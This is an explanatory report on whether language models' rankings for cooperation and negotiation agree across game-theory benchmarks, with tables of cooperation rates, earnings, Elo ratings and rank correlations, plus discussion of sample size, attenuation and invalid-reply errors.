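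GPT-5 clearly won this price negotiation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of the two models that lagged behind. Sonnet's cooperation rate in the battery was 69 percent, so its result fits the idea that cooperative models concede more. But Opus 4.5, which had almost the same cooperation rate, was among the leading models in negotiations with several issues. This difference would be surprising if cooperativeness in dilemmas mostly determined how much a model conceded, although the two results come from different kinds of negotiation.

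Opus 4.5 also shows that skill at claiming value doesn't always come with skill at creating it. It competed well for shares against other models but created significantly less value with its own copy than the students did with each other. GPT-5 did well at both. Besides its high joint gain in self-play, it took an average of 60.3 percent of the surplus in 68 price negotiations with trained students. In a job negotiation with several issues, where it had the planning software and the students had just received coaching, it took 46.2 percent, which was not statistically significantly different from an even split.

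Cooperating in dilemmas doesn't rule out bluffing in negotiations either. Zhu and colleagues used another language model to identify lies in the transcripts. Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3 percent in negotiations with several issues and 50.4 percent in the price negotiation. They suggest that bluffing is easier when only the price is at stake, because negotiators argue over price using claims about costs or rival quotes that the other side can't check.

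Negotiators that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, and those with a better reputation, again as judged by a language model, tended to get a smaller one. Both associations were weak. A difference of one standard deviation corresponded to about 1.9 percentage points for lying and 1.8 for reputation. This is some evidence that more agreeable negotiators concede more, but reputation in a negotiation isn't the same as cooperation in a dilemma.

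A newer arena has more models but a less suitable score. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Kaggle's Game Arena, where 39 models play ten games. One is a bargaining game in which each side's valuations of the items are private. The overall ranking reduces every match to a win, a draw or a loss. A pair of models that reaches an excellent deal can therefore produce the same record as a pair that reaches a poor one, so the ranking gives no credit for creating value.

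Seven of the 39 models are also in the 38-game battery. The table compares their cooperation rates with their overall ratings in the arena. Bargaining makes up only a tenth of the arena's total weight, and half of its games are board games such as chess.

| Model | Cooperation in the battery (%) | Overall arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 146.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100.3 |
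| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 177.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 208.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 227.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 86.5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 62, so rho = 1 − 6 × 62 / (7 × 48) = −0.11, calculated here. Skill at games in general therefore doesn't explain the cooperation ranking of these seven models. The correlation is near zero because GPT-5 Mini is last on both lists, while the other six models are in nearly opposite orders. Among those six, the three Gemini and GPT models all cooperate less than the Claude models and have higher ratings.

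The overall rating is a poor measure of bargaining skill. Plomecka and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose overall ratings were nearly equal at the time. Opus won most of the board-game matchups, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. A ranking based on bargaining alone could therefore relate to cooperation quite differently than the overall rating does.

The price negotiations in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) would add little to these comparisons. Only three of the five models in its round robin (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3) are also in the battery, which leaves only three pairs to compare.

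### One contest with both haggling and dilemmas

The Concordia contest scored agents on both bargaining and collective action under one system, so its results could in principle show whether the same agents do well at both. Its settings included haggling, strikes, alliances between villages, friends choosing a pub, and a reality show in which contestants play games such as the prisoner's dilemma. However, Smith and colleagues' published results rank agent designs rather than language models, because every team used the same model.

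The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. During two months of development, teams could test their agents on public scenarios and see their scores. The organizers then evaluated the agents on 14 scenarios the teams had not seen, with new partners and variations in time, place and number of players. In the final, the five best agents played one another and a baseline called the rational agent.

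On the unseen scenarios, the average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores varied greatly between scenarios, with an average near 0.9 in the easiest one. Only five agents did significantly better than the baseline. Several teams reported much higher scores during development, which suggests that they had fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. The ranking may still have stayed the same, because every agent's score could have fallen by about the same amount.

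The published results give each scenario's average score but don't rank the agents within it, so they can't show whether the best hagglers were also the best at organizing a strike. There is some indirect evidence. Before the contest, the organizers labeled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. A statistical model based on these labels and the agents' scores suggested that the best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, and that the lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behavior. Smith and colleagues also found that scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required negotiation, persuasion or coordination, among other skills. These results are compatible with several partly separate abilities, but for some agents, the labels predicted scores less accurately than the agent's average did.

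The final tests more directly whether the ranking lasts. The next table gives each finalist's place in the evaluation and in the final. The three voting methods in the last column all produced the same order.

| Agent | Evaluation, by Elo | Final, by Elo | Final, by voting methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaMind | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Fluffy Agent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Super Agent | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CGCal | 4 | 1 | 1 |
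| Loss Aversion Agent | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 5 | 6 |

The evaluation ranking was almost no guide to the order in the final. With the baseline counted as sixth of the six, rho between the two rankings is −0.14 by Elo and 0.26 by the voting methods, as calculated for this report. CGCal won the final under every method, but its place in the evaluation ranged from second to 13th depending on how Smith and colleagues combined the scores. The methods agree on the top three agents only in the final.

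Much of this reshuffling could be chance. Only 26 Elo points separated the five submitted finalists in the evaluation, and with a gap that size the stronger agent should win about 54 percent of the time. Selecting the top five also removed the large skill differences that would have made the ranking more stable. The baseline, which was 85 points behind the weakest of the five in the evaluation, still finished near the bottom of the final.

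A change of partners may also have played a part. In the evaluation, the agents faced characters designed by the organizers, while in the final they faced one another. MegaMind's designers had it choose a personality to counter its opponents, which may have worked better against the organizers' characters than against other contestants' agents. CGCal's designer had it look for common ground with the other agents while considering its own expected profit.

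## Why does a model's rank change when the rules, partners or wording change?

When separately built benchmarks rank models differently, it is impossible to tell why from the rankings alone, because the benchmarks differ in too many ways at once. Experiments that keep the models fixed and change one thing at a time are more informative. The most useful is CoopEval, which tested six models on the same four dilemmas under six sets of rules.

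### Six models under six sets of rules

In the simplest version, the models play each dilemma once. The other five versions each add a mechanism meant to make cooperation worthwhile.

When the game is repeated, there is an 80 percent chance after every round that the same players meet again, so a game lasts five rounds on average and nobody knows which round is the last. Each player sees the previous three rounds. In this suite's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points per round. If the partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for good, a player who always cooperates earns 10 points per game on average. A player who always defects earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 7 on average.

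Reputation also involves several rounds, but players get a new, randomly chosen partner in each one. In the simple version, players see what their current partner did in recent rounds. In the extended version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps them tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment.

Mediation lets players have a mediator move for them according to a published plan. One good plan cooperates for both players if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Under this plan, delegating never earns less than choosing a move directly. Contracts attach payments to moves. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the partner does, while defecting earns 1. Under both mechanisms, the models propose the plans or contracts and vote on which one to use.

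Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players, although their proof for simple reputation uses a weaker definition of equilibrium. In practice, how much the models earned and which models earned the most varied greatly between mechanisms. The table gives average earnings over the four dilemmas, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Simple reputation | Extended reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
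|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.111 (3) | 0.624 (3) | 0.375 (2) | 0.273 (3) | 0.863 (2) | 0.557 (5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.085 (5) | 0.627 (2) | 0.284 (5) | 0.146 (5) | 0.868 (1) | 1.055 (2) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.133 (2) | 0.650 (1) | 0.200 (6) | 0.089 (6) | 0.853 (3) | 1.138 (1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.143 (1) | 0.588 (4) | 0.325 (4) | 0.281 (2) | 0.760 (4) | 0.831 (3) |
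| GPT-4o | −0.132 (6) | 0.496 (6) | 0.344 (3) | 0.259 (4) | 0.243 (6) | 0.450 (6) |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.090 (4) | 0.535 (5) | 0.399 (1) | 0.315 (1) | 0.583 (5) | 0.778 (4) |

These scores are earnings, not cooperation rates, on the earlier scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). With contracts, scores can exceed 1 because a player may also receive payments from others.

The next table compares repetition first with simple reputation and then with mediation.

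| Model | Rank, repetition | Rank, simple reputation | Squared difference | Rank, mediation | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 2 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 1 | 6 | 25 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5 | 1 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 60 | | 6 |

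Replacing one familiar partner with a series of new ones largely reverses the models' order. Spearman's rank correlation (rho) between the repetition and simple reputation results is 1 − 6 × 60 / (6 × 35) = −0.71. Adding a mediator to a single round gives a similar order to repetition, with rho = 1 − 6 × 6 / (6 × 35) = 0.83. Both values are calculated here from the published means.

The reversal is less certain than a correlation of −0.71 suggests. Under both repetition and simple reputation, every model's published error range overlaps every other model's, and six models is a small sample for a rank correlation. The result also depends heavily on Gemini 3 Flash, which accounts for two of the six entries. Without those two, rho between repetition and simple reputation is 0. Removing only GPT-4o, the oldest model, makes it −0.90. The safest reading is that Gemini lost its lead when partners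 changed, and that the other four models' ranks under repetition did not predict their ranks under reputation.

Gemini's fall probably has to do with how the models play the first round. In the first round under reputation, when nobody has a record, every model except the two Gemini entries undercut or free-rode 50 to 100 percent of the time in the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game. In the traveler's dilemma, a player who generously names 5 against a partner who names 2 earns nothing, while the partner earns 4. Under repetition, the generous player can respond to the same partner in the next round, but under reputation it plays someone else.

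Tewolde and colleagues found that models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. If this explains the ranking, Gemini came last under simple reputation partly because it was more cooperative than the others.

### When the last round is known

Tewolde and colleagues hid when their repeated games would end, but many benchmark suites announce the last round. Defection in a known last round can't provoke retaliation. In a ten-round game, a player who reasons backward will also see that if both players are going to defect in round ten, cooperating in round nine can't preserve any later cooperation, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

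*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* gives the cooperation rate in each round for nine of its 25 models, pooled over the ten-round cooperation games.

| Model | Round 1 (%) | Round 9 (%) | Round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
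| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

In round nine, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperate almost equally often. In round ten, the last, their cooperation rates are 57 points apart, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperates about as often as GPT-5 Nano. The rank correlation (rho) between the two rounds, calculated for this report, is 0.67. It would be lower if the four Claude models didn't lead in both.

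An average over ten rounds mostly hides this difference. If Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated as often in round ten as in round nine, its average would have been only 5.4 points higher. In a suite of three-round games, the last round would count for a third of the score, so defecting at the end would lower a model's score much more.

The 57 percent figure for Opus doesn't explain why it keeps cooperating. The study raises the possibility that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that they simply don't reason backward from the end. The figure also pools different games, so a model could reach 57 percent by always cooperating in some and always defecting in others.

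Older models responded more uniformly to knowing when a game would end. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-round public goods game with groups of three, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The players knew how long the game would last, and cooperation collapsed toward the end for all three models. Players within a group increasingly made the same selfish choice.

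### Friendly and hostile partners

Most models adjust to their partner's last move, but by very different amounts. Suppose that one invented model, Ginkgo, cooperates 90 percent of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Another, Hazel, cooperates 50 percent of the time after cooperation and 30 percent after defection. If a partner cooperates in a share p of rounds, a model's expected cooperation rate is

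p × (rate after cooperation) + (1 − p) × (rate after defection).

With a friendly partner who cooperates 80 percent of the time, Ginkgo's rate is 72 percent and Hazel's is 46. With a hostile partner who cooperates 20 percent of the time, Ginkgo's rate falls to 18 percent and Hazel's only to 34, so their order reverses even though neither model has changed. Their rates are equal when the partner cooperates about 43 percent of the time.

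Game length can also change which model ranks higher in self-play, where each model plays a copy of itself. Suppose both players cooperate in the first round. Two Ginkgos rarely recover from a defection, so their cooperation rate falls by a tenth of its current value each round. Two Hazels' rate settles at 37.5 percent. Ginkgo ranks higher over ten rounds, averaging 65 percent cooperation to Hazel's 45, but lower over thirty, averaging 32 percent to Hazel's 40.

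Real models differ in a similar way. In the 38-game battery, how the 25 models rank by how often they cooperate after a partner cooperates is almost unrelated to how they rank after a partner defects (rho = −0.19, calculated here). The table applies the formula above to seven of these models, chosen to show the range of responses. The last two columns are calculated here and assume that only the partner's previous move matters.

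| Model | After cooperation (%) | After defection (%) | Expected with a partner who cooperates 90% of the time (%) | Expected with a partner who cooperates 10% of the time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 84.0 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6 | 0.3 | 75.3 | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2 | 18.3 | 62.3 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 47.9 | 25.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3 | 24.1 | 45.9 | 26.5 |
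| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 | 15.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first in this group with friendly partners and fifth with hostile ones. It falls behind Ministral 14B once partners cooperate less than about 31 percent of the time. GPT-5 Nano ranks last in both cases because it hardly responds to its partner. The lowest ranks can therefore be stable across suites even when the top ones aren't.

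Which model is "more cooperative" here depends partly on what one wants from cooperation. Opus cooperates with partners who cooperate and stops when they defect, much like tit for tat. Ministral and DeepSeek R1 forgive more, which can restore cooperation after a mistake but also lets a persistent defector benefit. The forgiving models have a higher cooperation rate than the reciprocating ones when a suite is full of defectors, and a lower rate when it is full of cooperators.

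A model's earnings also depend on its partners. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.557 against an even mix of the six models. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice to the occasional defectors, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. When they simulated users switching to better-performing models, those two lost users and Claude's score rose to 0.798.

### Goals, personalities and stakes

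Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, while the sample prompt for the 38-game battery doesn't include a goal. A model told to maximize its points only has to work out when cooperating will earn it more. Without a stated goal, it also has to choose one, and models trained differently may choose different goals.

The stated goal could explain part of the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rates in the two suites, but the number of rounds differed too. The battery was designed to vary the stated goal, but those variations were never run at scale, so neither suite isolates its effect.

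Huynh and colleagues gave models a cooperative or a selfish personality in the same public goods game. With the selfish personality, Claude 3.5 Haiku contributed about 2 percent of the time, Mistral Large about 1 percent and GPT-4o never, so the instruction removed nearly all the differences between the models. With the cooperative personality, the models did differ, and Claude cooperated more than Mistral. A benchmark that gives models an explicit selfish goal can therefore be bad at ranking their dispositions, even if it tests well whether they understand incentives.

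Prompting models to reason about what the other players are thinking has a milder effect. When Kumar and colleagues did this with 41 models, play moved on average 0.035 closer to the social optimum on their scale from 0 to 1, a little over half the benefit they associate with a tenfold increase in model size. Like their comparison of games, this average can't show whether the ranking changed.

The size of the payoffs can also matter, even though multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the logic of a game unchanged. Huynh and colleagues ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with penalties as payoffs, so lower was better, and multiplied the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, Mistral Large defected more when they were large, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Two suites that use the same game with payoffs on different scales could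 therefore rank GPT-4o and Mistral Large differently.

Some of this may reflect confusion rather than a response to stakes. When the penalties were smallest and the prompt was in Vietnamese, Claude seemed to misread the numbers and tried to increase its penalty.

### The same game in different words

Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested the effect of wording with a bluffing game. Each player draws a private number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least that high. The higher claim earns 3 points, but the opponent can challenge it, and a player caught bluffing loses 4. The bluff rate counts only draws of 3 or less. GPT-4o Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played ten games against copies of themselves under each of three descriptions: a narrative about claims and challenges, a formal account of the rules, and a version that gave little more than the payoffs.

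| Description | GPT-4o Mini, bluff rate | Claude Haiku 4.5, bluff rate |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Formal | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Payoffs only | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Claude's bluffing rate barely changed, while GPT-4o Mini's rose about eightfold. In the narrative version, Claude clearly bluffed more often. In the other two versions, GPT-4o Mini bluffed slightly more often, but the gaps were only a little more than one standard error. The rewording removed Claude's lead but may not have reversed the ranking.

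The three descriptions also differed in content. Only the narrative used the word "bluff" and gave an example of one, but it didn't show the range of claims the player could make each round, as the other two did. Either difference could have influenced GPT-4o Mini. An earlier version of the study reported that the new descriptions eliminated bluffing, but Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew that result after tracing it to an error in their analysis software.

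The experiment doesn't show that rewording a social dilemma would have an equally large effect, because bluffing isn't the opposite of cooperation. Kumar and colleagues reworded social dilemmas and coordination games and found no credible effect on how close the models came to the social optimum. Their standard prompt addressed the model as a numbered player and listed the "game rules", while the alternative described a "group decision-making study" in ordinary prose and called each game an activity. The printed prompts for the public goods game also give different group sizes, with eight members in one and five in the other.

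The two findings are compatible because Kumar and colleagues estimated an average over many models. If rewording moved half the models 0.1 closer to the optimum and the other half 0.1 farther away, the average wouldn't change, but many models' ranks could. A test of whether wording affects rank would correlate the models' scores under one prompt with their scores under the other.

Translating a prompt seems to affect a model's rank more than paraphrasing it does. In Huynh and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, models with lower total penalties in English tended to have higher ones in Vietnamese. In their public goods game, GPT-4o with a cooperative personality contributed far more in English than in Vietnamese, while Mistral Large contributed almost equally in both. These results are evidence that language can change the ranking, but they cover only three models, all from 2024, so they don't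 show how often it does.

### Telling a model that its partner is similar

Telling models one fact about their partner can also change their ranking. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told each model, as a percentage, how similar its partner was to it. The payoffs stayed the same. Each model made ten decisions at every similarity level from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten.

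| Models | Cooperation when similarity isn't mentioned | At 80% similarity | At 100% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | About 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 0% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | About 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | A random mix | A random mix | A random mix |

Without the similarity score, every model except GPT-4o almost always defects, so GPT-4o ranks as the most cooperative. At 100 percent similarity, six models cooperate more than GPT-4o.

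A selfish player could have a reason to respond this way. Suppose both players would otherwise defect and earn 1 point each, but if one switches to cooperation, the other will too with probability b. With the payoffs in CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, switching earns 2 points if the partner follows and nothing if it doesn't. The average is 2b, which is more than 1 point when b is above one half. The six responsive models reached full cooperation somewhat above that threshold, between 60 and 80 percent similarity.

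The argument is controversial because it treats a player's own choice as evidence about what the partner will do, an approach called evidential decision theory. A player who considers only what its choice can cause will defect even against an exact copy, because its move can't affect the copy's. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and rarely about the welfare of both players. The new ranking therefore probably reflects different ways of reasoning about decisions more than different levels of concern for the partner.

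Cooperation also depended on how the prompt presented the score. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described how different the players were instead of how similar. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. When the prompt named a test that the score supposedly came from, Claude's cooperation rose steadily with similarity, without the odd drop to zero at 100 percent.

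The models were bad at judging whether the score was relevant. When the prompt described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified it as uninformative, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100 percent.

### What moves all the models, and what reorders them

Two models swap ranks when a change in the rules, partners or wording raises the lower-scoring model's score relative to the other's by more than the original gap between them. The average size of the change is therefore a poor guide to whether the ranking will change, since a large change that affects every model equally preserves the order, while a small, uneven one can reverse it if the models start close together. The results from Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this, with rho again calculated for this report.

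| Change in the rules | Change in average earnings | Rho between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Single round to repetition | +0.52 | 0.43 |
| Repetition to contracts | +0.21 | 0.83 |
| Repetition to mediation | +0.11 | 0.83 |
| Simple to extended reputation | −0.09 | 0.83 |
| Repetition to simple reputation | −0.27 | −0.71 |
| Repetition to extended reputation | −0.36 | −0.66 |

Moving from repetition to simple reputation lowered every model's earnings, but by very different amounts. Gemini without reasoning started 0.12 ahead of Qwen3-30B but fell behind it, because Gemini lost 0.45 and Qwen3-30B lost only 0.14. Moving to mediation halved GPT-4o's earnings and raised those of the other five models, but this changed the ranking little because GPT-4o was already last.

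Changes to the incentives seem the most likely to shift all models in the same direction. In the public goods game run by Huynh and colleagues, each player could contribute 10 points, and the experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before dividing them among three players. A contributor therefore got back 3.7, 6.7 or 9.7 points from its own 10. Cooperation rose with the multiplier for all three models and in both languages. Explicit instructions to be selfish also shift models in the same direction, but they can leave so little cooperation that the models' ranking is almost meaningless.

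Models change rank mostly when the new conditions call for a rule about how to respond to others. Models that behave alike in other conditions behave differently when the game has a known last round, or when their partner is hostile or similar to them. Changes in wording are harder to classify, because paraphrasing had little average effect across 41 models, but a new description of the bluffing game greatly changed one model's behavior and left the other's unchanged.

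## How many models does a trustworthy rank correlation need?

Many of the comparisons so far use only four to eight models, so chance or faulty data can produce a high or low correlation. About 11 models are enough to detect strong agreement between two suites, and about 30 to detect moderate agreement. These numbers assume that the scores are sound and the models are independent, but both assumptions often fail in practice.

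### Counting the possible orders

There are 24 ways to rank four models (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). If two suites' rankings were unrelated, the second suite would be equally likely to produce any of the 24 orders, so it would match the first suite's order with probability 1/24 and reverse it with the same probability. A two-sided p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one, in either direction. With four models, it can't be lower than 2/24, or about 0.083. That is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so even perfect agreement between the two suites wouldn't be statistically significant.

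Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.017. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal is significant, according to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*. The next table gives the significance threshold for larger samples, from a University of Washington list. The last column shows the uncertainty around a moderate correlation of 0.5, calculated with a formula from *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*. The formula converts rho to z = arctanh(rho), adds and subtracts 1.96 × √((1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3)), and converts the results back. It is only approximate for very small samples.

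| Models | Rho needed for significance | 95% interval around a rho of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.886 | −0.57 to 0.94 |
| 8 | 0.738 | −0.36 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.648 | −0.23 to 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.525 | −0.05 to 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.400 | 0.11 to 0.76 |

A rho of 0.5 among six models could reflect anything from substantial disagreement to nearly perfect agreement. None of the six-model correlations calculated from CoopEval's earnings reaches 0.886 in absolute value, including the −0.71 between repetition and simple reputation.

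The same formula gives the figures of 11 and 30 models, the sample sizes at which true correlations of 0.8 and 0.5, respectively, would be significant about four times in five. The first figure is close to the minimum of ten that Perlitz and colleagues recommend for comparing benchmarks, because results from smaller sets depend heavily on which models they include. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which quotes this advice, used 15 models, giving a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. This is precise enough to distinguish strong agreement from little or none, but not moderate agreement from either.

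A small sample can still rule some things out. In GAMA-Bench, the correlation between the public goods game and the diner's dilemma was −0.20 across 13 models, with an interval from about −0.68 to 0.40. This is evidence against strong agreement between the two games, but not evidence that they rank models in opposite orders.

Some researchers report small-sample correlations without testing them for significance. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared its ranking of five models with four other benchmarks and found a Kendall's tau between 0.00 and 0.60, which it calls "descriptive rather than significant". That caution is reasonable because two random orders of five models have a tau of at least 0.60 about 12 percent of the time.

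Testing many pairs of games can also produce false positives. The ten cooperation games in the 38-game battery form 45 pairs. Even if none of the games were related, about two of the 45 correlations would, on average, pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. Researchers can guard against this with a method such as the Holm correction, which makes the threshold stricter to account for the number of tests.

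### A correlation of −0.95 that disappeared

Even a highly significant correlation can come from faulty data. Pechon-Elkins and Chun published the first version of their study in March 2026 as *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*. Seven models played one another and copies of themselves, and received a separate Elo rating for each of several abilities. A bluffing game was meant to measure strategic reasoning, and a clue game was meant to measure perspective-taking. In the clue game, a storyteller gives a partner a clue to one of six surreal scenes and predicts how confident the partner will be in their guess.

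The two sets of ratings had an ordinary correlation of −0.95 (p = 0.001). In a common robustness check, Pechon-Elkins and Chun left out each model in turn, and the correlation stayed between −0.99 and −0.93. They suggested a trade-off between empathy and adversarial reasoning.

The real explanation was empty replies, a problem already described for Kimi K2 in the promises game that also affected other models and games. When a model used up its limit of 1,024 tokens (fragments of words) before answering, the software recorded a default move. The table compares the original ratings with the share of moves that later proved valid.

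| Model | Clue game rating | Bluffing game rating | Valid moves, clue game (%) | Valid moves, bluffing game (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1681 | 1187 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1634 | 1258 | 76.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1581 | 1499 | 35.3 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1463 | 1571 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1406 | 1680 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1386 | 1651 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
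| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1333 | 1687 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The three models with many invalid moves have the three highest ratings in the clue game and the three lowest in the bluffing game. Leaving out one model at a time couldn't reveal the problem, because at least two of the three always remained.

Default moves replaced Kimi K2's unusable replies, so the same failure looked like a different trait in each game. In the bluffing game, the default was to claim 1, the lowest possible number, so Kimi looked like a very poor bluffer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, and the other models lost every game against Kimi. The first version of the study described this as "strategic defection timing". In the control auction, the default was to bid half of the item's private value, which is the equilibrium bid. About 89 percent of Kimi's replies in the auction were unusable, and each one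 counted as perfect play.

Models that always answered also got distorted ratings, because a rating depends on every game a model plays. The default player in the bluffing game claimed 1 and challenged any claim of 5 or more. Suppose a model that always answers draws a 2 against this player. If it claims 4, its bluff goes unchallenged and it earns 3 points for the higher claim. If it claims 6, it earns the same 3 points but loses 4 for being caught, and the default player gains 4. The model's rating therefore depends partly on how well its play suits a fixed rule in the software. Among the four models with valid data in both games, the original ratings in the table have a correlation of about −0.85, calculated here. After Pechon-Elkins and Chun removed the invalid data and recalculated the ratings, the correlation was −0.36, although an improved rating method may explain part of the change.

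Better statistics alone didn't solve the problem. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun improved their rating method but kept the invalid moves, the correlation among all seven models was still −0.81, with a corrected p-value of 0.046. With only valid data, the correlation among four models was −0.36, with a 95 percent interval from −0.96 to 0.85. They concluded that the data couldn't answer the question and withdrew the claim.

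Even that wide interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated it by resampling games, so it reflects how much the result could change if the same models played again, but not if the study had used different models. This matters for another pair of abilities, measured by the clue game and the prisoner's dilemma. Five models had valid data for both, and their scores had a correlation of 0.89, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.96, but the corrected p-value was 0.25. The estimate is fairly precise for those five models, but five are too few to show that the two abilities are correlated across models in general.

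Similar errors could make cooperation suites appear to agree or disagree. If a model leaves 30 percent of rounds unanswered and cooperates in 90 percent of the rest, software that counts unanswered rounds as defections gives it a cooperation rate of 63 percent. Two suites that both do this could rank the same models as uncooperative because both penalize long reasoning. If only one does it, their rankings could differ even if each model behaves the same way in both.

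*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found weak agreement between two cybersecurity benchmarks that tested the same ten models on similar tasks. Kendall's tau was 0.29 for rating the severity of vulnerabilities and 0.24 for identifying attackers. The disagreement may be due to the benchmarks' incompatible rules for extracting answers from replies. With ten models, chance could also account for much of it.

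### Random error lowers correlations

Even when every reply is valid, scores contain random error because each model plays a limited number of games. If the errors in two suites are independent, they pull the expected correlation toward zero. This effect is called attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first suite × reliability of the second).

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the multiplier is √0.42, or about 0.65. We would therefore expect two suites that measured exactly the same trait to correlate at only 0.65, and a true correlation of 0.8 to appear as 0.52. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that the formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations.

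Researchers can reverse the calculation to estimate the true correlation. The 0.54 between the 38-game battery and the promises game would become 0.83 if the reliabilities were 0.6 and 0.7, but only 0.60 if both were 0.9. The correction is risky when the reliabilities are uncertain, because dividing by an underestimate can greatly inflate the result. In one test with image data, *Measured or Real?* (2026) found that the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1 in 70 of 100 image classes.

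The best evidence on the reliability of cooperation scores comes from Kumar and colleagues. They drew smaller samples from their 50 simulations per model and found that about 20 were enough for stable estimates. Their published standard errors also give a rough estimate of reliability. The largest was 0.253, on a scale where the standard deviation between models is 1. Squaring it gives an error variance of 0.064, and so a reliability of at least about 0.94. If two games were both this reliable, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.75, so random error can't explain most of the disagreement between games in this battery.

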